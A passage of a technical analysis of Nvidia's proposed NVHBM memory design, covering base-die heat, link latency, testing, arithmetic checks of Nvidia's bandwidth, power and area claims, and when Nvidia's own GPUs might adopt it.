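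DRAM is also more sensitive to heat than a processor. Its cells leak faster as they get hotter, so the controller has to refresh them more often, which leaves less time for reads and writes. Yogananda and Li assume that the refresh rate doubles above 85°C and that the stack must stay below 95°C. *StreamDQ* (2026), a proposal to decompress model weights in a custom base die, warns that too much heat can flip stored bits and concludes that only low-power circuits belong there. Its simulation showed a small local temperature rise that stayed within the limit.

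The controller itself seems to be a low-power circuit. In Yogananda and Li's model, the complete controller and its buffers use 0.49 watts. The link matters much more, and its effect depends on how much energy it uses for each bit it carries. They estimate the hottest DRAM temperature in a stack of sixteen dies as

peak temperature = 85°C + 2.33°C per watt × change in base-die power

and compare links of different efficiency, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit:

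| Link energy | Change in base-die power | Peak DRAM temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 pJ per bit | +1.94 W | 89.5°C |
| 0.4 pJ per bit | about 0 | about 85°C |
| 0.3 pJ per bit | −0.96 W | 82.8°C |

A base die with a controller can therefore run cooler than a standard one if its link saves more power than the controller adds. The 0.6 figure comes from a working 3-nanometre UCIe link, and 0.3 is the UCIe target. In 2024, Nvidia researchers published a die-to-die link that used 0.19 pJ per bit at 25.2 Gb/s per wire, and Yogananda and Li include it among their examples. Nvidia hasn't said whether NVHBM uses a link based on that design, and a faster link may need more energy per bit.

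The model has two weaknesses as a guide to NVHBM. It assumes memory running at 8 Gb/s per pin, while NVHBM would probably carry about twice as much data, which would roughly double the link's effect on temperature. It also treats the base die as a single source of heat, which leaves out hot spots. A narrow link concentrates its power in a small area, so the DRAM directly above can overheat even if total power falls.

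Memory makers consider these hot spots a serious problem. Samsung expects power density in the PHY to rise from 0.5 watts per mm² in standard HBM4E to more than 2.0 in HBM5. At Hot Chips it presented a "heat path block" that carries heat away from the PHY, and reported that the block lowers peak temperature by more than 35% when it covers over half of the PHY. In May, SK hynix (2026) announced iHBM, which places pieces of a silicon-based material in the package to conduct heat away from the die-to-die PHY. The target is more than 30% less thermal resistance, according to ServeTheHome's report of the SK hynix talk.

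ServeTheHome reports that Micron, speaking about HBM generally, listed more active DRAM, taller stacks and more advanced base dies as sources of extra heat, and suggested liquid cooling and new ways of bonding the dies as remedies. Deep News' *Custom Architectures and Vertical Stacking Take Center Stage as HBM Evolution Accelerates*, a secondhand account, reports that Micron's speaker called the base die one of the hottest parts of the stack and said that designers increasingly have to plan HBM around heat from the start.

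Heat is also the main reason to use an advanced logic process for the base die. A controller would fit on a die made with an older process, but it would be larger and use more power. AnandTech's *TSMC Readies Next-Gen HBM4 Base Dies, Built on 12nm and 5nm Nodes* reports TSMC's figures for HBM4: logic made on the 5-nanometre process uses 35% as much power as on the 12-nanometre one at the same speed, and takes up 39% of the area. TSMC plans to make custom HBM4E base dies on a newer 3-nanometre process. Newer processes cost more, and SemiAnalysis notes that even Samsung's 4-nanometre base die is more expensive than its rivals' HBM4 base dies. Nvidia has not disclosed which process NVHBM uses.

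### The link may add delay

In both designs, a read request crosses the interposer and the data comes back, so the distance hardly changes. The new link can add delay because it serializes data to send it over fast wires and deserializes it at the other end. Moving the controller to the base die does not remove these steps.

Estimates of the delay vary widely. Yogananda and Li assumed that the link takes 10 nanoseconds in each direction, and found that a read in an otherwise idle system took 20 to 23 nanoseconds longer. Das Sharma and colleagues, who work at Intel and AMD, calculate a round trip of only 3 nanoseconds for a UCIe memory link. By their account, this would be faster than the equivalent part of their existing HBM3 interface, which they measured at 6 nanoseconds. But they got the 3-nanosecond figure by counting clock cycles in a design, and a finished product could be slower. NVHBM's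 latency could be slightly lower or noticeably higher than HBM4E's, and Nvidia has not published a figure.

A processor can maintain bandwidth despite extra delay by requesting more data before the earlier data arrives. The amount in transit must equal the bandwidth multiplied by the delay. At 4 TB/s, an extra 20 nanoseconds means 80,000 more bytes in transit per stack, or 2,500 more reads of 32 bytes each. The processor and the base die need enough buffer space to keep track of these reads. When Yogananda and Li increased the link delay to 40 nanoseconds each way but limited each channel to 128 requests, sequential bandwidth fell by 7% to 16%.

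The delay should rarely be a problem for reading model weights, since the processor can determine far in advance which data it will need. But programs that have to read one value to find the address of the next would incur the full delay at every step.

### Testing and diagnosing faults

Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that HBM faults were already the leading cause of GPU failures in large data centres. Deep News reports that Micron's speaker cited Meta's data showing that HBM accounted for about 17% of unexpected interruptions during Llama 3 training. The materials in the package expand by different amounts as they heat up, and Micron listed the resulting stress as a main challenge for reliability.

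A bad stack discovered late can ruin a package that contains a costly processor and several good stacks, so SK hynix tests each completed stack before it leaves for packaging. According to ServeTheHome's report of the company's talk, packaging companies used to attach memory last but now attach HBM first, so the stacks have to survive the stress of every later step. A conventional base die has circuits and ports for testing, as *DL-PIM* (2025), a paper on computing inside memory, describes.

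With NVHBM, the memory maker has to test a controller and a high-speed link as well as the DRAM. It can test the base die before stacking, but some faults appear only when the die is hot or connected to working memory. If the controller fails after stacking, a dozen or more good DRAM dies become unusable. In a standard design, the processor company would be responsible for a faulty controller, and the memory maker could still sell the stack to someone else.

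Faults in service could also become harder to diagnose. If a processor in a standard system keeps receiving wrong data from one address, its engineers can use their own controller to send test commands to that part of the DRAM and see which row or bank fails. With NVHBM, they would depend on the diagnostic functions in Nvidia's controller. The fault could be in a core die, a via, the controller, the link or the processor, and three companies might need to compare their records to find it. Das Sharma and colleagues list reliability in their slides as a remaining challenge for memory on die-to-die links, including how to handle intermittent and permanent memory faults.

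A logic base die has room for better diagnostic and repair tools. Samsung's custom HBM design includes self-test circuits and sensors for temperature, voltage and ageing. It also has a block of SRAM that can replace small groups of failed DRAM cells on any channel, whereas standard stacks have a limited number of spare cells in the core dies. Features like these could make an NVHBM stack easier to diagnose and repair than a standard one, provided that Nvidia includes them and gives XPU designers access to the results, but Nvidia mentioned neither in its announcement.

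## Do Nvidia's performance figures add up?

Each of Nvidia's main figures for NVHBM is possible under favourable conditions, but some are inconsistent with each other, and no single chip could have all the benefits in full. Nvidia has published no test results, so outsiders can only check the figures by doing the arithmetic and comparing them with measurements and models of similar memory. The wording below comes from Nvidia's corporate post and its longer technical post.

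| Subject | Nvidia's wording | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | "up to 30% more memory bandwidth per stack" | Technical post |
| HBM power | "15% lower HBM power usage" (in a table, "up to 15%") | Technical post |
| Interface area | "reduces PHY and support area by up to 67%" | Technical post |
| Compute area | "frees up to 25% more area on XPU compute die" | Corporate post |
| Compute area again | "up to a 30% increase in available main-die silicon" | Technical post |
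| Layout | "up to 80% more usable silicon across the entire layout" | Technical post |
| Data centre | "up to 15,000 additional XPUs in compute headroom" | Technical post |
| Speed | "30% overall end-to-end performance increase per XPU" | Technical post |

The coverage is easy to misread because the number 30% appears three times with three meanings. HotHardware promised a 30% gain in AI chip speed in its headline, which is the end-to-end figure in the last row, not the bandwidth figure. The article adds "assuming it pans out that way". Nvidia derives the end-to-end figure by combining the largest possible gains in bandwidth and area, but it drops the words "up to" and presents the result as if it were typical.

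Five days after the announcement, Counterpoint Research objected that Nvidia had disclosed no baseline. By its account, the 67% figure is the only one outsiders can check, because it follows from the number of pins. The bandwidth, compute area and performance figures all compare NVHBM with HBM4E, which was not yet shipping.

### Faster than which HBM4E?

A 30% gain over HBM4E could mean 3.3 to 5.3 TB/s per stack, because published speeds for HBM4E vary. A roadmap from the Korean university KAIST, reported by Wccftech, lists HBM4E at 10 Gb/s per pin. Tom's Hardware reported speeds of up to 12.8 Gb/s in an article on TSMC and GUC's plans. Samsung's samples run at 14 Gb/s, and Rambus, which designs memory interfaces, uses 16 Gb/s in its example. The last column below compares the resulting NVHBM stack with Samsung's 17 Gb/s stack, the fastest standard HBM4E announced so far.

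| Baseline rate per pin | Baseline bandwidth | With 30% more | Compared with standard HBM4E at 17 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gb/s | 2.6 TB/s | 3.3 TB/s | 24% slower |
| 12.8 Gb/s | 3.3 TB/s | 4.3 TB/s | 2% slower |
| 14 Gb/s | 3.6 TB/s | 4.7 TB/s | 7% faster |
| 16 Gb/s | 4.1 TB/s | 5.3 TB/s | 22% faster |

The figures in the first row would hardly be an advance. Samsung has already demonstrated ordinary HBM4 at 13 Gb/s per pin and 3.3 TB/s, according to *ISSCC 2026*, a SemiAnalysis conference report by Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026). Nvidia is presumably using a faster baseline.

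### How much room a smaller interface frees

The 67% reduction in interface area is plausible, but without a pin count from Nvidia it is harder to check than Counterpoint suggests. The narrow link modelled by Yogananda and Li allows a rough check. At 4.93 mm², it is 75% smaller than their 20 mm² standard PHY and 67% smaller than their 15 mm² one. The match with Nvidia's figure is probably a coincidence, since the modelled link serves memory at only 8 Gb/s per pin. If its area grew in proportion to carry 13 Gb/s, it would take up 8 mm², and the reduction would be only 47% to 60%.

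The 25% gain in compute area is harder to accept. Suppose the memory interface, including the controller, takes up a share s of the compute die. Shrinking it by 67% frees 0.67s. The other circuits started with 1 − s, so their area grows by

gain = 0.67s ÷ (1 − s)

The interface's share of the die, s, has to be about 27% for a gain of 25%, and 31% for the 30% gain that Nvidia gives elsewhere. The corporate post could also mean that the freed area equals 25% of the whole die, in which case s must be 37%.

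These are large shares for a big chip. In Yogananda and Li's model, the PHY and the movable controller circuits for each stack need about 22 mm² of the processor. On an 800 mm² compute die, close to the largest that chipmaking equipment can print, the memory interfaces for four stacks occupy 87 mm², or 11% of the die, and the formula gives a gain of about 8%. A gain of 25% would require ten stacks, far more than fit along two sides of the die.

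A smaller die could reach 25%. Four stacks would account for 27% of a 320 mm² die, which could just fit them if it were long and narrow. A custom accelerator built from several small compute dies might look like this, and "up to 25%" may describe such a design. The figure would probably be much lower for a chip with very large dies.

At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Samsung estimated that the controller takes up about 5% to 10% of a GPU's area, according to Financial News' *Samsung aims to give HBM a 'brain,' while SK builds ultra-high stacks* (2026). That is much higher than in Yogananda and Li's model, where the controller circuits for four stacks take up less than 1% of an 800 mm² die. Samsung's figure may be higher because it includes the PHY or other circuits around the controller.

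If Samsung's 5% to 10% covers the whole interface, the formula gives a gain of only 4% to 7%. If it covers the controller alone, the PHYs for four stacks take up another 10% of the 800 mm² die. Moving the whole controller and replacing the PHYs with the smaller link then frees 12.5% to 17.5% of the die, which gives the other circuits 15% to 22% more area. Even the top of that range is slightly below Nvidia's claimed 25% for a die of this size.

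Samsung also said that moving the controller could improve performance by 10% to 20%. The freed area alone would not explain that, because giving 5% to 10% of a die to other circuits makes them only 5% to 11% larger. Samsung must also be counting some other benefit, or assuming that performance increases by a larger percentage than the area of those circuits.

Nvidia's 25% and 30% might also refer to different things. The technical post illustrates the 30% with a diagram and says the compute die can "expand into the newly freed space". Taken literally, this describes a larger die rather than more room for compute on a die of the same size. The customer would then have to pay for the extra silicon, and large dies cost more per square millimetre because a defect is more likely to ruin them.

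Shrinking the processor's PHY frees space inside the compute die, but enlarging the die itself requires space on the interposer, where the stacks take up about as much room as before. The die also can't exceed the printing limit of about 858 mm², so it can grow by 30% only if it starts at 660 mm² or less. Experts expect the printing limit to shrink somewhat, according to heise online's *15,000 watts*.

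Nvidia's claim of 80% "more usable silicon across the entire layout" makes little sense if it refers to the compute die. By the same formula, the interface would originally have had to fill 54% of the die, or 44% if NVHBM removed it completely. Nvidia mentions the 80% straight after the simpler wiring on the interposer, so it may mean space there. Nvidia doesn't define "usable silicon", and the figure appears in neither its table of benefits nor its corporate post.

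### What 15,000 more XPUs implies

Nvidia's data-centre example implies how much power it expects an XPU's memory to use. One gigawatt can power 500,000 XPUs at 2,000 W each, so 15,000 more is an increase of 3%. To fit 515,000 into the same gigawatt, each XPU can draw only 1,942 W, so NVHBM has to save 58 W per XPU. If that is 15% of the HBM power, the standard memory in each XPU draws about 390 W.

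This calculation assumes that the XPUs use the whole gigawatt, but a real data centre also has to power CPUs, network equipment and cooling. If only 700 megawatts reached the XPUs, it could run 350,000 of them. Making room for 15,000 more would require saving 82 W per XPU, which implies HBM power of about 550 W.

Either figure is reasonable for a chip of this size. The KAIST roadmap allows up to 80 W for an HBM4E stack, so 390 W is enough for about five stacks and 550 W for about seven. According to heise online, the same roadmap lists 800 W for each GPU chiplet. In a 2,000 W package, two chiplets would leave 400 W for memory, which is almost exactly what Nvidia's example implies.

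Energy per bit is a stricter test because it determines how fast the memory could run on 390 W. Published values differ by a factor of two. *RPU* (2026), a paper on a chip for reasoning models, cites a reported 3.44 picojoules (pJ) per bit for HBM3E. The KAIST figures of 80 W and 2.5 TB/s work out to 4.0 pJ. Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026) report the highest values in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*. They ran a program that reads memory as fast as possible on three Nvidia H200 systems, and the memory drew 248 W on average at 4.52 TB/s. That is 6.9 pJ per bit and about 35% of the GPU's power budget. Their power model, built from tests of 36 older HBM2 chips, predicts about 6.7 pJ for HBM4 at 8 Gb/s per pin.

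| Energy per bit | Basis | Bandwidth that 390 W can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| 3.44 pJ | HBM3E, reported value in *RPU* | 14 TB/s |
| 4.0 pJ | HBM4E, calculated from the roadmap in Wccftech | 12 TB/s |
| 6.7 pJ | HBM4, model by Olgun and colleagues | 7 TB/s |
| 6.9 pJ | HBM3E, measured by Olgun and colleagues | 7 TB/s |

Five HBM4E stacks at 3.6 TB/s each have a peak bandwidth of 18 TB/s, so 390 W would not keep them reading at full speed by any of these estimates. That figure could still be the average power over a mix of workloads. *Upright DRAM on Logic* (2026), a simulation study of memory for language models, found that memory accounted for at most 6% of power while processing a long prompt, but 33% while generating text. For a 2,000 W XPU, those shares are 120 W and 660 W. A 15% saving would then make room for about 4,500 more XPUs in the first case and 26,000 in the second. Nvidia's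 figure of 15,000 is in the middle of this range, so it isn't an exaggeration if the 15% saving is right.

### Where a 15% power saving could come from

NVHBM moves the controller from the processor to the memory stack, and it is unclear whether Nvidia includes the controller's power in its HBM figure. If Nvidia compares whole stacks, the NVHBM figure includes a controller that the HBM4E figure leaves out, so the package saves slightly more power than Nvidia claims. If Nvidia leaves the moved controller out, the package saves slightly less. The effect is small either way, since Yogananda and Li estimate that the controller uses half a watt, well under 1% of an 80 W stack.

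The saving therefore depends mainly on the link. Yogananda and Li estimate that the standard interface uses 0.9 pJ per useful bit, counting both ends. Their narrow link uses 1.2, 0.6 or 0.38 pJ, depending on which published link design they assume. These three figures are higher than the link's energy per transmitted bit because packet headers and read requests double the traffic in their model.

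The most efficient link, which Nvidia's researchers designed, saves 0.52 pJ per bit. That is 15% of the total if HBM uses 3.44 pJ per bit, but only 8% if it uses 6.7 pJ. The saving includes the processor's end of the link, which Nvidia may not count as HBM power. The stack's half of the saving would be 4% to 8% of the total.

*RPU* attributes only 0.25 pJ per bit to the interface and most of the rest to moving data across the DRAM dies and up and down the stack. If that is right, the interface accounts for about 7% of HBM's energy, so NVHBM could not save 15% even if its link used no power.

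Other companies' claims suggest that the interface offers more room for savings than that. Marvell claims in *How do you get more data to the processor faster?* that custom HBM lowers interface power by over 70%. A 70% cut would save 0.63 pJ of Yogananda and Li's 0.9 pJ, or 16% of a 4.0 pJ total, so Marvell's 70% and Nvidia's 15% could describe nearly the same saving. A Samsung executive mentioned experiments in which a die-to-die interface cut power by more than half, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Accelerates Preparation of Next-Generation Products Including cHBM and zHBM*. He presumably meant power in the interface or the base die, since the DRAM above would still need its usual power.

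The base die could also save some power. Samsung's data from Hot Chips, as reported by ServeTheHome, show that newer logic processes reduce the power used by the circuits that relay signals between the vertical connections and the PHY. But standard HBM4E base dies will also be made in logic processes, so this saving counts towards Nvidia's 15% only if NVHBM's base die is made in a more advanced process. A 15% saving looks achievable but close to the most that a new base die and link could provide without changes to the DRAM.

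### Power at full speed

Nvidia claims more bandwidth and less power, but it doesn't state whether both hold at the same time. If NVHBM draws 15% less power while delivering 30% more data, its energy per bit relative to HBM4E is

0.85 ÷ 1.30 = 0.65

That would be a reduction of 35%. The other possibility is that NVHBM saves 15% when both kinds of memory deliver data at the same rate. If power then rises in proportion to bandwidth, NVHBM at full speed draws

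0.85 × 1.30 = 1.105

times as much as HBM4E at its own full speed, or about 10% more.

The second reading is much more likely. Cutting even the lowest published total, 3.44 pJ per bit, by 35% would save 1.2 pJ per bit. The entire standard interface uses only 0.9 pJ per bit in Yogananda and Li's figures, so even eliminating it would not save enough. The rest of the saving would have to come from the DRAM dies or the vertical connections, and Nvidia has announced no change to either.

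Faster memory also tends to use more energy per bit. In the model by Olgun and colleagues, the energy of an HBM4 read rises from 6.24 to 6.73 pJ as the rate per pin goes from 4.8 to 8 Gb/s, partly because opening a row takes more energy at higher rates. A higher voltage can add to this increase. Ahmad and colleagues report that Samsung's HBM4 reaches 11 Gb/s with less than 1 volt supplied to its core circuits, but needs a higher voltage to reach 13 Gb/s.

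Under the second reading, each XPU's memory in the data-centre example would draw about 430 W as NVHBM at full speed, compared with 390 W as HBM4E. Each XPU would need 2,041 W, and the gigawatt would hold 10,000 fewer XPUs instead of 15,000 more. NVHBM could still be worthwhile. Each XPU would have 30% more bandwidth, so the data centre's total output on purely memory-bound work would rise by about 27%.

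### The same watts cannot pay for everything

The technical post also suggests that lower HBM power can leave room for more compute on each XPU. An operator can use the 58 W saving for this or for additional XPUs, but not both. If the compute die uses the 58 W, each XPU still draws 2,000 W and the gigawatt still powers 500,000 of them.

The 58 W saved on memory is also far too little to power a compute die with 25% more circuits. In Nvidia's example, everything except the memory draws about 1,610 W. If that power grows in proportion to the area, 25% more compute needs another 400 W. The memory saving covers about a seventh of this, so the XPU would draw roughly 2,345 W. A one-gigawatt data centre could then power about 426,000 XPUs, each with 25% more compute, and its total compute would increase by less than 7%.

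Designers could fill the freed area with on-chip memory, which usually draws less power than arithmetic units, or add more arithmetic units and run them all at a lower voltage and speed, which gets more work out of each watt. Both options make use of the area, but neither turns 25% more area into 25% more speed at the same power.

### Is a 30% speed gain realistic?

Nvidia obtains its end-to-end figure by "compounding" the gains in bandwidth, area and power. "Compounding" can't mean multiplying here, because 1.30 × 1.25 is 1.63, which already exceeds that figure. The gains don't simply multiply because more bandwidth shortens the time an XPU spends waiting for memory, while more compute shortens the time it spends on arithmetic.

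Let f be the share of the original running time that is memory-bound, and let arithmetic take up the rest. If the memory is 1.30 times as fast and the arithmetic 1.25 times as fast, then

speedup = 1 ÷ (f ÷ 1.30 + (1 − f) ÷ 1.25)

For f = 0.5, this is 1 ÷ (0.385 + 0.4), or 1.27. The last column of the table shows the result if the power limit prevents the arithmetic from getting faster.

| Memory-bound share f | Both gains in full | Bandwidth gain only |
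|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.30 |

The formula gives 30% only for work that is entirely memory-bound. Such work doesn't benefit from the additional compute area, so the end-to-end figure is the same as the bandwidth figure. For any other mixture, the speedup is between 25% and 30% if Nvidia's maximums all hold, and it can be far lower if they don't.

The power saving could close the small gap for arithmetic-bound work, but only if the additional 25% of compute needed no power of its own, which is unrealistic. On that assumption, giving the saved 58 W to the rest of the chip increases its power by 3.6%, and 1.25 × 1.036 is almost exactly 1.30. Nvidia hasn't published its calculation, so it may have reached 30% in some other way. On the technical post, a summary that Nvidia labels as AI-generated attributes the gain to NVLink Fusion and NVHBM together,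 so the network may contribute to it.

The formula leaves out communication between chips and fixed delays. If these take up 40% of a text-generation step, as in the earlier example, and the rest is memory traffic, 30% more bandwidth makes the step only 1.16 times as fast. *Upright DRAM on Logic* shows that such overhead takes up a larger share of each step as memory gets faster. With 4 milliseconds of host time per step, the very fast memory it proposes is idle 71% of the time.

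It also treats memory traffic and arithmetic as if they happened one after the other. In practice, an accelerator often fetches the next data while it works on the current data, so the slower activity determines the total time. Accounting for this overlap doesn't change the range much, since a chip that improves one by 30% and the other by 25% still gains 25% to 30% overall. The last column of the table does change, because more bandwidth brings almost no gain if the arithmetic doesn't get faster and already takes nearly as long as the memory traffic.

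Nvidia has not disclosed NVHBM's capacity or latency, which could raise or lower the result. For example, a stack with more capacity than HBM4E would let an XPU serve more users at once.

### Measurements that would test the claims

The bandwidth claim will be the easiest to test once both products exist. A program that reads continuously from memory would measure the bandwidth each stack can sustain. Olgun and colleagues tested the H200 this way, and it reached 94% of its advertised 4.8 TB/s. A fair comparison would use stacks of equal capacity and the fastest HBM4E on sale at the time, and would state the HBM4E's pin rate.

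The power test needs two runs, one with both memories delivering the same bandwidth and one with each at its maximum. That would settle which reading of the 15% is correct. The power total should include the controller, wherever it is, and both ends of the link.

Both memories would also have to carry the same data. Olgun and colleagues found that HBM2 reads used 29.4% more current on average when the data made the wires inside the DRAM dies switch between 0 and 1. That is nearly twice the saving Nvidia claims, so testing the two memories with different data could hide the saving or appear to double it.

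The end-to-end claim is the hardest to test because nobody can put an NVHBM stack into a chip designed for HBM4E. A test would need two versions of one XPU, each with the best layout for its memory, generating text with the same model, conversation length, number of users and limit on total power. *Upright DRAM on Logic* shows that the power limit can change which memory is faster. With a 2,000 W limit, the study's fast memory gave the largest model 3.0 times the throughput of ordinary HBM, but with a 1,200 W limit it gave only 0.72 times.

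No company is likely to manufacture two versions of a large chip just for a test, but a designer choosing between NVHBM and HBM4E would have to simulate both. Annapurna has probably begun doing this for a future Trainium. If Amazon ever published those simulations, they would be better evidence than Nvidia's percentages.

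## When will Nvidia's own GPUs use this design?

Nvidia says it will use the technology in its own GPUs, but it hasn't named a generation or a date. The commitment is a single clause in the corporate post of August 2026, where Nvidia describes NVHBM as "built on the same technology that NVIDIA will use for future GPUs". The longer technical post doesn't repeat it.

Feynman, the GPU generation planned for 2028, will most likely be the first to use NVHBM. Nvidia's roadmap lists custom HBM for Feynman and standard HBM for the GPUs before it. Nvidia has never said that Feynman's custom HBM is NVHBM, but that is a strong inference.

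### The roadmap to 2028

Nvidia presented its current roadmap in March 2026 at GTC, its annual developer conference. Most of the figures below come from The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026). Rubin's last two entries are calculations: 288 GB is eight stacks of 36 GB, and Micron's HBM4 delivers about 2.8 TB/s per stack.

| GPU | Planned date | Compute dies | Memory | Stacks | Total bandwidth |
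|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | Second half of 2026 | 2 | 288 GB of HBM4 | 8 | about 22 TB/s |
| Rubin Ultra | 2027 | 4 | 1 TB of HBM4E | 16 | 32 TB/s |
| Feynman | 2028 | Stacked; number not disclosed | Custom HBM | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The 32 TB/s bandwidth given for Rubin Ultra looks too low. Divided among sixteen stacks, it comes to 2 TB/s each, or 8 Gb/s per pin, which is slower than the HBM4 in Rubin. The Next Platform says the same memory could in theory deliver 64 TB/s, and raises the possibility that Nvidia is limiting its speed to reduce power and heat. The 32 TB/s figure may also be an old target. The same article says bandwidth almost triples from Rubin to Rubin Ultra, which implies 11 to 13 TB/s for Rubin, about half of what Rubin's memory can now deliver. If Nvidia raised its target for Rubin, it may have done the same for Rubin Ultra without updating the slide.

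Press reports since March suggest that Rubin Ultra's memory is still changing. *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) reported in August that Nvidia was testing versions with much less memory because of the HBM shortage. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*, some had as little as 192 GB, and Nvidia also tested a return to HBM4. A month later, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported a move to shorter stacks.

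The date is in dispute too. In July, SemiAnalysis said that Kyber, the new rack for 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs, would be delayed to 2028 because of problems with a large circuit board inside it (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). Nvidia denied this and said its roadmap was unchanged (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then promised "giant amounts" of Rubin systems but did not address the Kyber rumour (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). A late rack would not necessarily delay the GPU, because Huang had said in March that Rubin Ultra would also work in the existing rack design.

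Nvidia may also release Rubin CPX, a GPU for long prompts, in 2027. It was missing from the March roadmap, but Schilling, in *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7*, reports that it is now due early that year with HBM4 instead of graphics memory. Nvidia held another GTC event in Washington at the start of December 2026, but the overview in Yang (2026), *Nvidia Announces Several Breakthroughs at GTC Washington*, a Chinese news report, does not cover the memory of future GPUs.

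The only evidence from Nvidia about Feynman's memory is therefore a label on the March slide. The 2025 roadmap had "next-gen HBM" in the same place, according to *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU* (Mujtaba, 2026). Huang described Feynman's processors and network in the keynote without mentioning HBM (NVIDIA, *Transcript*, 2026). The company's written summary lists memory among the things that Feynman will improve but doesn't specify a type (NVIDIA, 2026).

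### The 2025 reports of an Nvidia base die

Reports of Nvidia's plan for its own base die began a year before the announcement. In August 2025, TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Eyes Small-Scale HBM Base Die Production in 2027* (2025) relayed a story from the Commercial Times, a Taiwanese newspaper. The newspaper reported that Nvidia had started developing an HBM base die for a 3-nanometre process and planned small-scale trial production in the second half of 2027. Patel and colleagues also listed Nvidia's custom HBM and the offloading of memory controllers among the topics of their report that month.

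TrendForce called the story a market rumour but forecast that Nvidia would use standard HBM4E from SK hynix, with a 12-nanometre base die made by TSMC, in the first half of 2027. It expected Nvidia to move to customised HBM4E with a 3-nanometre base die from the second half of 2027 through 2028.

| Subject | Reports of August 2025 | Nvidia's posts of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Designer of the base die | Nvidia | Nvidia |
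| Circuits moved into it | Parts of the GPU's functions | The memory controller |
| Manufacturing process | 3 nm | Not disclosed |
| Timing | Trial production in the second half of 2027 | Not disclosed |
| Memory maker | SK hynix | Several, not named |
| Use by other companies | Through NVLink Fusion | Through NVLink Fusion |

The reports were right about the designer, the kind of circuits and the route to other companies' chips. That makes their other claims more credible but doesn't confirm the process or the date, and the date was reported more than a year ago. Part of the schedule already looks optimistic, because Samsung plans to begin mass production of HBM4E only in the first half of 2027. A GPU that uses it is unlikely to ship in quantity before the second half.

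The Commercial Times also doubted that the base die would do much harm to the firms that help cloud companies design chips. It reasoned that cloud companies had invested in their own chips to depend less on Nvidia. Amazon's agreement to work on NVHBM shows that at least one cloud company will consider using an Nvidia part in its own chip.

### Why Feynman is the likeliest first user

Rubin already ships with HBM4, so Rubin Ultra is the earliest candidate, but it probably won't use the design. NVHBM needs Nvidia's interface on the compute dies, and Nvidia would have had to choose that interface well before March 2026, when Huang said Rubin Ultra was "taping out", meaning its design was going to the factory. Yet the roadmap Nvidia showed that day listed HBM4E for Rubin Ultra and "custom HBM" only for Feynman.

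The reported tests with HBM4 support the same conclusion. If the reports are accurate, the Rubin Ultra versions being tested have the standard interface, so Nvidia would need to redesign their compute dies to attach NVHBM.

The main evidence for an earlier start is TrendForce's 2025 forecast of customised HBM4E in the second half of 2027, when Rubin Ultra would be on the market. But a base die can be customised without moving the memory controller onto it. SK hynix could make Nvidia a faster 3-nanometre base die that keeps the JEDEC interface, and Rubin Ultra could use it without any change to the GPU. This would bring some of the speed of NVHBM but wouldn't free any space on the compute dies. The Commercial Times date also fits Feynman better, because a base die that is only in trial production in late 2027 could be ready in volume for a GPU launched in 2028, but probably not for one launched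 in 2027.

It would also be strange for Nvidia to develop two custom base dies at once, one for Feynman and another for its partners. The August post nearly rules this out, since it describes one technology for both Nvidia's own GPUs and its partners. Feynman is the only GPU on the roadmap with custom memory, so either it will use this technology or Nvidia was referring to GPUs it hasn't announced.

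The weak point in this argument is that "custom HBM" can refer to different designs. heise's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* (2026) also reports that Feynman will be Nvidia's first GPU with custom HBM, but describes almost the reverse of NVHBM. In its account, customers design the logic that controls the stack and build it into their own processors, which moves circuits out of the base die. The article appeared five months before Nvidia described NVHBM, and its account fits less well with what Nvidia has said since.

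It is also unclear which generation of DRAM Feynman will use. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026), it will most likely be a custom form of HBM4E, with more than 1 TB expected per GPU. Mujtaba and Jon Peddie Research (2026) both allow for HBM5, the generation after HBM4E. If Feynman uses HBM5, it could have a newer version than the one Nvidia is offering to partners. The August statement would still be true, because the same technology needn't mean the same product.

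Some later coverage dropped these qualifications. In October 2026, *Saját NVHBM memóriát fejleszt az NVIDIA*, an article on the Hungarian site HardverFokusz.hu, reported as fact that Nvidia is making NVHBM for Feynman, with a 3-nanometre base die from TSMC and core dies made with 1c, a recent DRAM manufacturing process. It gives no source. The details are plausible and agree with the 2025 reports, but they may come from those reports and so may not be independent evidence.

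If Nvidia's first GPU with NVHBM is Feynman, it is about two years away. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen 'Feynman' GPUs to be built with TSMC's 1.6 nm A16* puts Feynman's launch in the second half of 2028. A partner's chip with NVHBM could come out around the same time or earlier, although Trainium4 is probably too early to use it.

In the meantime, Nvidia can also speed up text generation with technology it licensed from Groq, whose chips keep all their data in on-chip SRAM. Huang said at GTC that Rubin GPUs will handle the attention part of decoding, while Groq chips handle the feed-forward layers, which contain many of the model's weights. This reduces memory traffic to HBM, so Nvidia has less need to rush custom memory into a 2027 GPU.

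### What a GPU designer could do with the space

Rubin and Rubin Ultra both have four stacks per compute die. In Yogananda and Li's model, four stacks running at 13 Gb/s per pin would free about 35 to 55 mm² of the die, depending on the size of the standard PHY and assuming that the new link's area grows in proportion to its speed. The savings would be 4% to 7% of an 800 mm² die and total 140 to 220 mm² across a package with four dies and sixteen stacks.

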